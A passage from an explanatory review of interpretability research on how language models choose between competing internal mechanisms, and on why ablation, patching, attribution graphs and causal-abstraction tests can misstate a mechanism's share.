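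Ranking heads by their average effect can also miss influential ones. Campregher and colleagues describe a head in layer 24 of Pythia-6.9B that favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average contribution was only 0.03 logits, but the standard deviation across prompts was 0.78.

### What tips the balance between memory and context

Rewording the prompt can matter as much as changing the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues asked "What company developed iPhone?" after the false statement, GPT-2 gave the true answer 50% of the time, compared with 5% when it had to complete a repeated sentence. The two sets of prompts differed somewhat, but repetition does seem to encourage copying. When they combined the question format with the boosted heads, the model gave the true answer to 64% of all 4,329 prompts. It often gave neither the true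 answer nor the false one, but when it gave one of the two, it chose the true answer 94% of the time.

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) built on this work with a larger comparison, testing 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on capitals and five other kinds of fact. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often (rank correlation 0.53).

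Part of this trend exists because small models had not learned some of the facts tested. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt contained no false statement, so copying had no competition from recall. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could usually recall capitals and official languages, so the two mechanisms did compete on those questions.

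The 2023 study also found that models answered from memory more often for countries that appear frequently in text. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same relationship in 17 of their 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B. A model trained on far more text may store even rare facts reliably. Their estimate of word frequency may also not have matched Qwen's training data, which is not public.

Later training also shifts the balance, but in no consistent direction. Training the base Ministral-3 models to follow instructions raised the rate of remembered answers by 21 percentage points on average, while similar training lowered it by 13 points in Qwen3. Changing only the wording of the question could shift the rate by up to 95 points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of copied answers from 29% to 93%,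 but similar filler lowered the rate in many other models. Results from a single prompt format are therefore weak evidence of which mechanism is generally stronger in a model.

The conflict between provided text and learned knowledge persists in more capable models. *Task Matters* (2025) tested GPT-5.2 on tasks that required it to use only the text provided. The model scored about 31 points lower when the text implausibly contradicted its learned knowledge than when there was no conflict.

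How reliable a claim appears also affects whether a model follows it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) kept the false claim fixed and changed how the prompt introduced it. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim on 90% of prompts with wording such as "The grass is definitely purple", but on only 14% when the prompt called the claim an unverified rumour.

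The researchers found a direction in the model's activity that separated the two versions, then swapped the values along it between matching prompts at eight layers. They report effects of 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, but these scores add the effects of swapping both ways, so a complete reversal would score 200%. A one-way swap therefore moved the model's choices by an average of about 34% of the gap in Qwen and 15% in OLMo. These values clearly influence the choice, but most of the effect of the wording must reach the answer in other ways.

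Another experiment by Shih and colleagues tested whether a direction present in the model also affects its choices. They learned an authority direction from questions about either countries or states and applied it to the other topic. The direction distinguished the two kinds of wording almost perfectly, but changing it at any single layer moved the model's choices by less than 4 percentage points, compared with natural gaps of 45 and 49 points.

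### Copying a pattern and recognising a task

Models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. For instance, a model given "hot → cold, big → small, tall →" may answer "short". Two kinds of attention heads seem to contribute to this ability, which is called in-context learning.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) attributes much of in-context learning to induction heads, which continue earlier patterns. An earlier head first adds information about the preceding token to each position. The induction head then attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token there. If "tall → wide" occurred earlier in the prompt, an induction head would make "wide" more likely after the next "tall →".

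Function-vector heads instead combine information from the examples into a vector that represents the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Later layers can apply this vector to a new input. If a prompt contains "tall → wide" among many correct pairs of opposites and ends with "tall →", the induction head would raise the probability of "wide", while the function vector would raise the probability of "short".

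Researchers have mostly ranked induction heads and function-vector heads by removing them, and what they can conclude depends on which heads they remove as a control. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compared removing induction heads with removing random heads from the same layers. This comparison can show that induction heads matter, but not whether they matter more than function-vector heads.

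*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads directly. It mean-ablated the top heads of each kind and concluded that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. The two groups share few heads, but function-vector heads also score fairly high on tests for induction. The researchers left the top induction heads intact when they ablated function-vector heads, and vice versa, so that ablating one group would not also remove part of the other mechanism.

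Whether function-vector heads or induction heads matter more can depend on the measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that removing function-vector heads harmed learning from a few examples more than removing induction heads did, in all three models tested. The paper also measured how well the models predicted each token in texts of 4,096 tokens. Function-vector heads again mattered more early in a text, but their importance then levelled off while that of induction heads kept growing. Induction heads eventually mattered more in two of the models, one whose layers were added gradually during training and one that runs some layers twice. This makes sense because induction heads copy earlier patterns, and a longer text contains more of them.

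A further difficulty is that some definitions of in-context learning measure how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found that removing most other heads in small models increased this difference. Removing them made ordinary prediction worse, which left more tokens for in-context learning to predict.

The two kinds of head are also not sharply distinct. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue abstract patterns rather than exact tokens, and notes that their output can be seen as function vectors.

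### Four strategies in one small network

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a similar competition in a two-layer transformer whose circuits they could trace in detail. They trained it on sequences of ten symbols in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each sequence follows one of K tables, which give the probability of every symbol after every other. The network is not given the tables, so it has to infer the likely next symbol from the sequence.

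The researchers found four strategies, each with its own sparse circuit.

| Strategy | How the network predicts the next symbol | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Count symbols | From how often each symbol has occurred in the sequence | Early in training |
| Count pairs | From what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol | With more than about 94 tables |
| Recognise the table from single symbols | By recalling a table whose symbol frequencies match | With fewer tables, for a short time |
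| Recognise the table from pairs | By recalling a table whose pairs of symbols match | With fewer tables, after more training |

The network counts pairs with an induction head. In the sequence A B C A B D A, the first attention layer records which symbol came before each position. The second layer finds the two positions that follow an A, both of which hold B, and so predicts B. This works even for a table the network has never encountered.

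The network can recognise a table from pairs of neighbouring symbols. The first layer and its MLP encode each pair, and the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence into a single task vector. The last MLP combines this vector with the current symbol to recall the right probabilities. When the researchers replaced one sequence's task vector with another's, the network made predictions from the other sequence's table. This strategy makes good predictions from less of the sequence, but it works only for tables the network has memorised.

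Which mechanism the network ends up using therefore depends largely on the variety of the training data. The network memorises the tables when there are few of them and develops an induction head when there are many. In an intermediate range, it first learns to count pairs and later switches to memorised tables, which reverses the change Nanda and colleagues observed in modular addition. Above a second threshold, the general solution seems to last indefinitely.

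The better strategy does not always win. Gibson and colleagues explain the first threshold by a race between circuits, whose combined prediction is roughly

prediction = θ × circuit A + (1 − θ) × circuit B

Training raises θ when circuit A gives the correct symbol more probability than circuit B does. The updates to circuit B contain the factor 1 − θ, so they shrink as θ rises. If θ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.1. An early lead for A can therefore prevent B from developing, even if B would eventually have made better predictions.

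Two experiments support this explanation. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the number of tables needed for it to outcompete memorisation. Labelling each sequence with the table it came from, which speeds up memorisation, raised that number about tenfold. Near the threshold, the outcome also depended on the random starting weights. With 94 tables, some copies of the network developed an induction head early, and others never did.

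The network is much simpler than a language model, which can use both mechanisms on the same text. But the experiments show that which mechanism becomes major can depend on how fast each one forms, as well as how well it eventually works.

### Gradient descent inside the network

A third proposal is that a model learns from examples by running gradient descent internally. Gradient descent is the usual method for training a network, and each step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Under this proposal, attention can imitate such a step on a small temporary model while the network's own weights stay fixed.

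The simplest case is a rule of the form y = wx, with w starting at 0. For squared error, one step of size η gives

w = η × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …)

The prediction for a new input x is therefore

wx = η × (x₁x × y₁ + x₂x × y₂ + …)

An attention head without the usual softmax can calculate the same sum. It multiplies the new input by each example's input and uses the products to weight the examples' outputs. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.2, both calculations give 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6.

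This proves that a suitably constructed attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, but not that ordinary language models do so. They use softmax attention, and completing "tall →" is not a linear regression problem. Even if a model's predictions matched those of gradient descent, the model could be using another method, because many methods find the rule y = 2x from these two examples.

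The ablation experiments on language models offer little support for gradient descent, because they rank heads by induction and function-vector scores and don't isolate a gradient step. The circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced count symbols or recognise tables, but their task was not regression, so the finding doesn't rule out gradient descent elsewhere. Gradient descent may also be hard to distinguish from function vectors, since w in the example above is a summary of the task calculated from the examples. For now, there is no good basis for calling gradient descent a major mechanism in ordinary language models.

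### A board and many local rules in Othello

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, and a disc may do so many times in a game. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the game as a way to study what a transformer learns from lists of moves alone.

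Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters and predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates a representation of the board and then uses it to predict which moves are legal.

Simple rules are enough for the second step. A rule involving three squares in a row might be that a player can move to c4 if c4 is empty, the opponent holds d4 and the player holds e4. Across all directions and line lengths, 960 such rules cover every legal move. The four centre squares need no rules because they are occupied from the start. A complete set of local rules would therefore be exact, and the network would make mistakes only if some rules were missing or unreliable.

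These rules depend on who currently holds each square, which the list of moves does not give directly. The network can therefore contain both a readable board and a collection of heuristics, where some rules compute the board and others use it. Finding the board does not show that the network updates it with a single general procedure.

The experiments in which researchers altered the network's stored board are the closest thing here to a direct test between mechanisms. Rules based directly on the list of moves would still have favoured the moves that were legal on the original board, but the network's predictions followed the altered board. The stored board was therefore a major influence on those predictions.

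Training probably encouraged this. The network learned from random legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Keeping track of the board helped the network predict which moves were legal, which rules about good play would not have done.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the same result in several architectures. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. The models also learned similar features of the board. This is strong evidence that all seven contain information about the board layout, but it does not measure how much their moves depend on that information.

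### A sport outvoted by an apology

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds using an approximate path and an exact one, also has competing paths for answering a question and declining to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted it to name, in one word, the sport Michael Batkin plays. It responded with an apology and a statement that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

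The researchers' graph of the first word of this reply contains two paths. Features related to sport promote the name of a sport, but the researchers describe this path as "outvoted" by a group of "can't answer" features, which promote the apology.

The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default. Features that respond to any user-assistant conversation activate them directly, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for well-known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

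To test this, Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

The format of the input can also reverse the result, even with the same model weights. Without the usual markers of a conversation, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Initial training on text rewarded plausible guesses, while later training taught the model to avoid them when it acts as an assistant.

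The balance also depends on how familiar a name is, which can lead to mistakes. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a well-known paper he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, probably because his name was familiar, even though the model lacked the answer. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

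The evidence for this circuit is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline to answer a question about Michael Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from that quarter.

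## Why removing a mechanism can misstate its share

Researchers who remove or change part of a model observe the altered model but draw conclusions about the intact one. Other parts may take over the work of a removed mechanism, so the test understates its share. Patching may also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which overstates that pathway's share. The circuit chosen for testing may itself be only one of many that fit the model's behavior, or may leave out part of the computation.

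### Later components that compensate

The best-known case of compensation comes from the name task, in which GPT-2 has to predict that John bought flowers for Mary. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced much of the answer to three "name mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Removing all three reduced the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" by only about 5%, because eight other heads, which normally contribute little, copied the name instead.

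Suppose a head adds 2.0 logits to the correct answer's lead. When researchers remove the head, later components add 1.6 logits more than usual, so the lead falls by only 0.4. A plain ablation gives this 0.4, which measures how much worse the model does without the head. To decide which mechanism is major on a set of inputs, we need the 2.0 logits that the head contributes in the intact model.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model with 7 billion parameters could cause a later one to contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The model's developers had not used dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and would have been an obvious cause of such backups.

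Compensation can also occur without a backup. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a GPT-2 head that lowers the logit of a word in the prompt when earlier layers already predict it. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" reaching this head is weaker, so the head lowers its logit by less. This mechanism explained 39% of the self-repair in the name task.

Layer normalisation can also make removing a head understate its contribution. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 logit to the lead and everything else contributes 2.0. If removing the head shortens the residual stream from 10 units to 9, the final rescaling multiplies everything that remains by 10/9. The lead then falls from 3.0 to 2.22, a drop of 0.78 instead of 1.0, although no other part has changed its output.

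In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. They found self-repair throughout, though it was usually incomplete. Its size varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the removed head's original contribution, so researchers can't correct for it by multiplying every ablation result by the same factor.

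Several mechanisms may also produce the same answer even when nothing has been removed. A study of Llama-2 7B, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that several pathways produced the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning. One took it from the question, a second from the solved examples and a third from the reasoning the model had already written. Removing one pathway might change few answers even if it normally supplies a third of the answer's lead.

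The best check for self-repair is to measure a component's direct effect with all later activity held fixed, then let the later components respond and compare the results. The direct effect misses mechanisms that work through later layers, so researchers can test those by removing them together with their suspected backups.

Nikankin and colleagues found that removing many applicable arithmetic rules at once did much more damage than removing one. Overlap between the rules, self-repair or both could explain this.

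A small loss after a mechanism is removed could mean that the mechanism is minor or that other parts of the model have compensated for it. A large loss is usually easier to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B loses about three quarters of its correct additions without 28 neurons. Self-repair would make that loss smaller, so the neurons may contribute even more than the loss suggests.

### Routes that a patch switches on

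Patching can create the opposite error when researchers replace a component's activity along a single direction instead of replacing all of it. Suppose a layer's activity has two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Later layers are unaffected by *x* and would be strongly affected by *y*, but *y* is zero on both prompts.

If researchers copy either coordinate from B to A, the output does not change. But they might instead patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1), which mixes the two coordinates. A and B differ along this diagonal because they differ in *x*, so the patch has to subtract 1 from both of A's coordinates to match B's position along it.

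| What the patch copies from B to A | Activity on A after the patch | Change in *y* |
|---|---|---|
| *x* only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| *y* only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activity | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The position along the diagonal | (0, −1) | −1 |

The diagonal patch activates a dormant pathway by changing *y*, which changes the output even though *y* did not contribute to the difference between the original runs. A search for the most effective direction would select this diagonal over *x*, because *x* has no effect on the output.

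In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this problem an interpretability illusion and reported examples in the name task and in factual recall. To detect it, they split a direction into a part that affects the output of later weights and a part that doesn't. If patching only the first part has no effect, the combined direction is probably misleading.

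Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this description in a reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that researchers would consider good, and that the examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. A direction can contain some activity that later layers ignore and still carry information that the model uses.

A small change to the example shows why the two sides can disagree. If the activity is (1, 0.1) on A and (−1, −0.1) on B, the model uses *y*, but only slightly. Copying all of B's activity changes *y* by −0.2, while the diagonal patch changes it by −1.1. If the output depends linearly on *y*, the patch makes the effect of this real pathway look 5.5 times as large as it is.

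For ranking mechanisms, whether the patch creates activity outside the normal range matters more than whether "illusion" is the right word. A direction that can control the output may have little influence when the model runs normally. Researchers should therefore compare the patch with one that replaces the whole activity, and check how strongly later layers respond in ordinary runs.

The same concern applies to the 16 directions that carry the sum in Llama-3.1-8B, because researchers found them with a trained search. But when the researchers silenced the 28 neurons that write to those directions, the model could no longer do most additions. A dormant pathway is unlikely to explain that result, because the experiment removed activity instead of creating a new combination. The enlarged circles used to steer calendar answers are weaker evidence that the model normally uses such circles.

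### Different circuits for the same computation

A circuit can score perfectly on an ablation test without being the only one that works. One example is a network with four hidden units that should output 1 when exactly one of its inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1.

| Unit | When it equals 1 | Weight on the output |
|---|---|---|
| P | At least one input is 1 | 1 |
| Q | At least one input is 0 | 1 |
| R | Only *a* is 1 | 2 |
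| S | Only *b* is 1 | 2 |

The network outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 1.5. With all four units active, the sum is 4 when exactly one input is 1, and 1 otherwise. P and Q alone give the right answer on every input, and so do R and S alone. P and Q check that the inputs are neither both 0 nor both 1, while R and S separately detect the two cases where exactly one input is 1.

Seven of the 16 possible subsets of these units produce no errors. Removing any single unit doesn't change the answers, so a researcher who tested the units one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

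In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for valid explanations of small networks trained on logical functions. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, a network could have several error-free circuits, each circuit could have several interpretations, and several different algorithms could match the network's internal behaviour. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network. In the arithmetic debate, evidence that one algorithm fits a model therefore does not show that no other algorithm would fit it just as well.

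*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the June 2026 paper by Bayat Makou and colleagues, tests whether the same problem occurs in language models. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target word next. The researchers drew words from four frequency ranges and a control mixture, and searched for a circuit three times in each of these five conditions. Repeating this in five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

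In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same condition overlapped by 38.5% on average, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different conditions. The difference was small but statistically reliable. Circuits for rare words were also larger in four of the five models. These results could suggest that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

To test whether the connections that appeared in only one of the five conditions were specialised, the researchers added them to the connections that appeared in all five. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in the condition the added connections came from and by 73.3 points in the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. The supposedly specialised connections therefore helped with words of any frequency.

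Repeated searches within one condition also gave different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the circuits' connections appeared in all three searches, but the circuits worked about as well on one another's test prompts as on their own. Across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on another search's prompts was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own prompts.

The search method helps explain this. It removes connections one at a time, as long as each removal doesn't change the output too much. If two connections can carry the same information, the search can remove one, but removing the other would then change the output too much. Small differences between prompts can determine which one remains.

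For 69 of the 75 circuits, removing the circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to zero. So these circuits were sufficient for most of the model's performance and contained something necessary, but they were not unique. Removal probably had this effect because the circuits shared the attention heads that do the copying.

The researchers also checked that their method could detect specialisation. They trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised pairing after another. In six models that used separate components for these rules, the tests detected both the structural and the functional difference. The word-frequency result therefore does not mean that all differences between circuits are unimportant, nor does it rule out specialisation at particular token positions or within individual components.

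The remedy is to repeat the search, keep the connections that most searches find, and test each circuit on the other conditions. An average overlap of 54% between the neurons for two arithmetic operations, for example, does not show how similar the mechanisms are. Swapping activity between conditions, as researchers did with symbols, text and code, gives better evidence.

### What attribution graphs leave out

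The graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 describes a simplified copy of the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such copies by training a network of features to reproduce the output of the MLPs. When these features replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the copy predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence.

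To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction to the copy for everything its features miss, and hold its attention patterns and normalisation at their values in the original model. These steps guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match does not show that the two use the same mechanisms.

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect later nodes but have no traceable inputs. In one example graph, the features had a replacement score of 0.61, meaning that 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. Simplifying a graph for readers typically removes about 90% of the nodes and a further 20% of the explained behaviour.

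Suppose a graph with a score of 0.61 contained two visible paths, one with 35% of the influence and the other with 26%. The larger path would look like the major mechanism, but the other 39% could come from a single hidden mechanism or from many small effects. The graph can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it ranks only the mechanisms that the researchers traced.

Some omissions come from holding attention fixed. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", an induction head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies "Sally". The graph shows that the first "Sally" promotes the second, but not why the model attended to the first. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right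 year.

The copy may also compute an answer differently from the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one version of the method showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. Another version, whose features can write to many layers at once, showed a single early step instead. If the original model uses the longer chain, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism even though its answer is correct.

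To measure such differences, the researchers made the same changes to the copy and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew in later layers. When the researchers removed a feature from the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. Graphs are therefore useful for choosing experiments, but researchers need to test the proposed mechanism in the original model, as these researchers did when they replaced Haiku's 6 + 9 feature.

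Ameisen and colleagues describe Haiku's addition as a "Graph of Heuristics" because simple rules feed into more precise ones. For example, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both activate features for numbers ending in 5. But their method penalises features for being active, which probably favours many narrow rules over a few waves that respond to every number. So the fact that rotation is absent from the graph is only weak evidence that Haiku does not use it.

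### Redundancy in decomposed weights

Parameter decomposition avoids some of these problems by dividing the model's own weights instead of training a substitute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. The method split the model's weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, each of which reads one direction and writes to another. On average, 205 of these parts mattered at each token position.

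One test counts a part as unimportant for a prompt only if it can be removed in any combination with the other unimportant parts without changing the output much. This keeps the test from discarding parts that cancel each other out. If one part adds 3 to the logit of "her" and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves that logit unchanged, so a test that only removed them together would discard both. Removing just one would change the logit and show that they matter.

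The difference was large for "The princess lost", where the model gave "her" a 58.6% probability of coming next. The researchers searched for a small circuit in two ways. The first search only required the circuit to work with all other parts switched off. The second also used an adversarial test, which looks for the combination of parts outside the circuit whose removal does the most damage.

| Probability of "her" | 6-part circuit | 150-part circuit |
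|---|---|---|
| Remaining parts switched off | 89.5% | 100% |
| Most damaging combination found | Below 0.05% | 44.3% |

The six parts carry the information that a princess is female and that "lost" is likely to precede a possessive. On their own, they predict "her" more confidently than the full model does. But they do not suppress the routes that make other words more likely, so they fail when some of those routes are active. The larger circuit contains more of the parts that suppress those routes.

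Bushnaq and colleagues found that a part's importance can also depend on which other parts are running. The model gave ">" a 54.7% probability of following "< u , v". Removing a group of attention parts in layer 1 reduced this to 1.5%. When everything outside the circuit they had found for this prompt was switched off, removing the same group left the probability near 100%. Under the adversarial test, removing the group from the circuit reduced the probability to 2.1%, much closer to the full model's result.

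However, adversarial removal can be too severe. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of removals, the decomposed model's outputs had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a strong enough search can exploit random interference from parts the model isn't using, which could make a valid explanation fail. This resembles the dormant-pathway problem. They do not yet know how much robustness to require.

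Decomposition also handles redundancy poorly, because it is designed to reproduce the output with as few parts as possible. Suppose two mechanisms each add 10 logits to the correct answer's lead over its only rival. Either one alone gives the correct answer a probability above 99.99%, so the decomposition needs to keep only one, even though both contribute equally.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) proposes a test for such omissions. The method decomposes only the weights needed for chosen inputs and groups the rest into a single catch-all part. The test removes a part from the resulting circuit and from the full model, then compares the effects. If the catch-all part contains a backup for the removed part, the removal should do more damage in the circuit.

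In the example above, removing the retained mechanism from the circuit leaves both answers equally likely, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.69. Removing it from the full model barely changes the output because the other mechanism is still there. The researchers flagged parts whose removal increased the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model but more than 0.2 in the circuit.

They first tried the test on a small transformer with known redundancy. During training, they randomly switched off one of its two attention layers, so that each layer learned to copy a number on its own. The test correctly flagged many of the attention parts.

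They then used it on two decompositions of language models. They found no sign of omitted backup mechanisms in a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Removing the parts specific to these completions had also stopped the model from making them, while barely affecting its predictions on other text. In a four-layer model, a 1,638-part circuit for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, seemed to omit some redundant mechanisms.

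Vigouroux and Sharkey call the evidence preliminary because the test works for only a small fraction of parts. It requires the backup to compensate almost completely in the full model, since larger disruptions make the two divergences hard to compare. The test can therefore miss partial backups, which are more common than complete ones in the self-repair measurements on ordinary text.

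## Tests that would rank mechanisms

A model may lose few answers when researchers remove a mechanism that normally does a lot of work, and it may change its answer when they push on a pathway it hardly uses. One experiment is therefore not enough to call a mechanism major and its rival minor. A more reliable procedure would have six steps:

1. Fix the inputs and the measure before running the tests.
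2. Describe each mechanism precisely enough to simulate it.
3. Run the model with both mechanisms, with each one alone, and with neither.
4. Keep every change within the range that the model's activity normally covers.
5. Include inputs on which the mechanisms predict different answers.
6. Repeat the tests on fresh inputs and in other models.

Fixing the inputs includes fixing the prompts that supply replacement activity for patching. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that these prompts partly define the task. If researchers patch the name task with prompts that contain a random name, they measure how the model chooses the right name over a random one, rather than how it produces the right name in the first place.

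A description is precise enough if it predicts the result of a change that nobody has tried. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested their account of Python imports this way. They took two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to the "np" completion and one specific to "pd", and swapped the directions that the parts in each pair write to. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The swap shows what each part contributes, which could not be learned from removing parts alone.

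Repeated tests that find no difference are informative only if they could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their comparison of circuits for rare and common words had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Swapping an intermediate value

An algorithm computes intermediate values, so researchers can test whether the model represents them. *Interchange interventions* do this by swapping a value between two runs of the proposed algorithm and making the corresponding swap between two runs of the network.

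*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes an algorithm that adds three digits by adding the first two and then adding the third. The intermediate sum is 5 for 2 + 3 + 4 and 7 for 6 + 1 + 8. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on 2 + 3 + 4 but replace the activity that supposedly holds the intermediate sum with the corresponding activity from 6 + 1 + 8. If that activity holds the sum of the first two digits, the network should answer 7 + 4 = 11, as the algorithm does when 5 is replaced with 7. If it holds only the second digit, the answer should be 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, and if it already holds the total, the answer should be 15.

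This test is based on causal abstraction, a theory in which an algorithm is a correct simplified description of a network if the two respond in the same way to matching interventions (*Causal Abstraction*, 2023). In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

The result depends on where researchers look for the value. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) stresses that a network implements an algorithm only relative to an alignment, which matches each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network. Researchers usually find an alignment with distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the model's activity so that swapping the values along a few of the rotated directions between inputs has the effect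 the algorithm predicts.

Mueller and colleagues used this method to look for a carry variable in two-digit addition. If a model solves 17 + 25 by carrying, replacing its carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1 8B, swaps at the best layer gave the predicted answer 65% of the time. That figure overstates how well the swaps worked, because about a quarter of them required no change in the answer. In Gemma-2 2B, the swaps did no better than chance. The same method did much better on multiple-choice questions, where it found the position of the right option in Llama with 91% accuracy. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that a rotation can't isolate.

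### When any algorithm fits

A more flexible mapping might isolate a variable that a rotation can't, but the test becomes meaningless if there is no limit on flexibility. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can map any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task.

The proof mainly assumes that the activity at each layer still distinguishes every input from every other, and that each possible output can be produced by some activity at that layer. The swap then succeeds because a sufficiently complex mapping can identify both inputs from the swapped activity, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and supply activity that makes the network give that answer.

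Researchers have trained such mappings in experiments. In the name task, a non-linear mapping reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex mapping fitted the proposed algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model.

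Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model is a better control than testing the mapping on fresh inputs. If the algorithm fits the untrained copy equally well, the fit is weak evidence of what the trained model learned. Fresh inputs are still a useful check, because the theorem does not guarantee that a mapping will work on inputs it was not trained on, but they are not sufficient, because the researchers already measured accuracy on held-out data.

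Even linear mappings can produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) trained a mapping on Pythia-1B to make the gender of a subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The model does not follow such a rule, but the mapping succeeded by joining two unrelated directions, one that separates "man" from "woman" and one that affects the number of the verb. Unlike the dormant pathways that a diagonal patch can switch on, both directions may be active in normal use.

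The carry in Llama-3.1-8B had the same problem. Rotations alone could not isolate it, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two directions could. One combination of these directions distinguished problems with a carry from those without, and another raised or lowered the answer by 10. The researchers could also connect the carry signal to changes other than 10, which would not be possible with a real carry.

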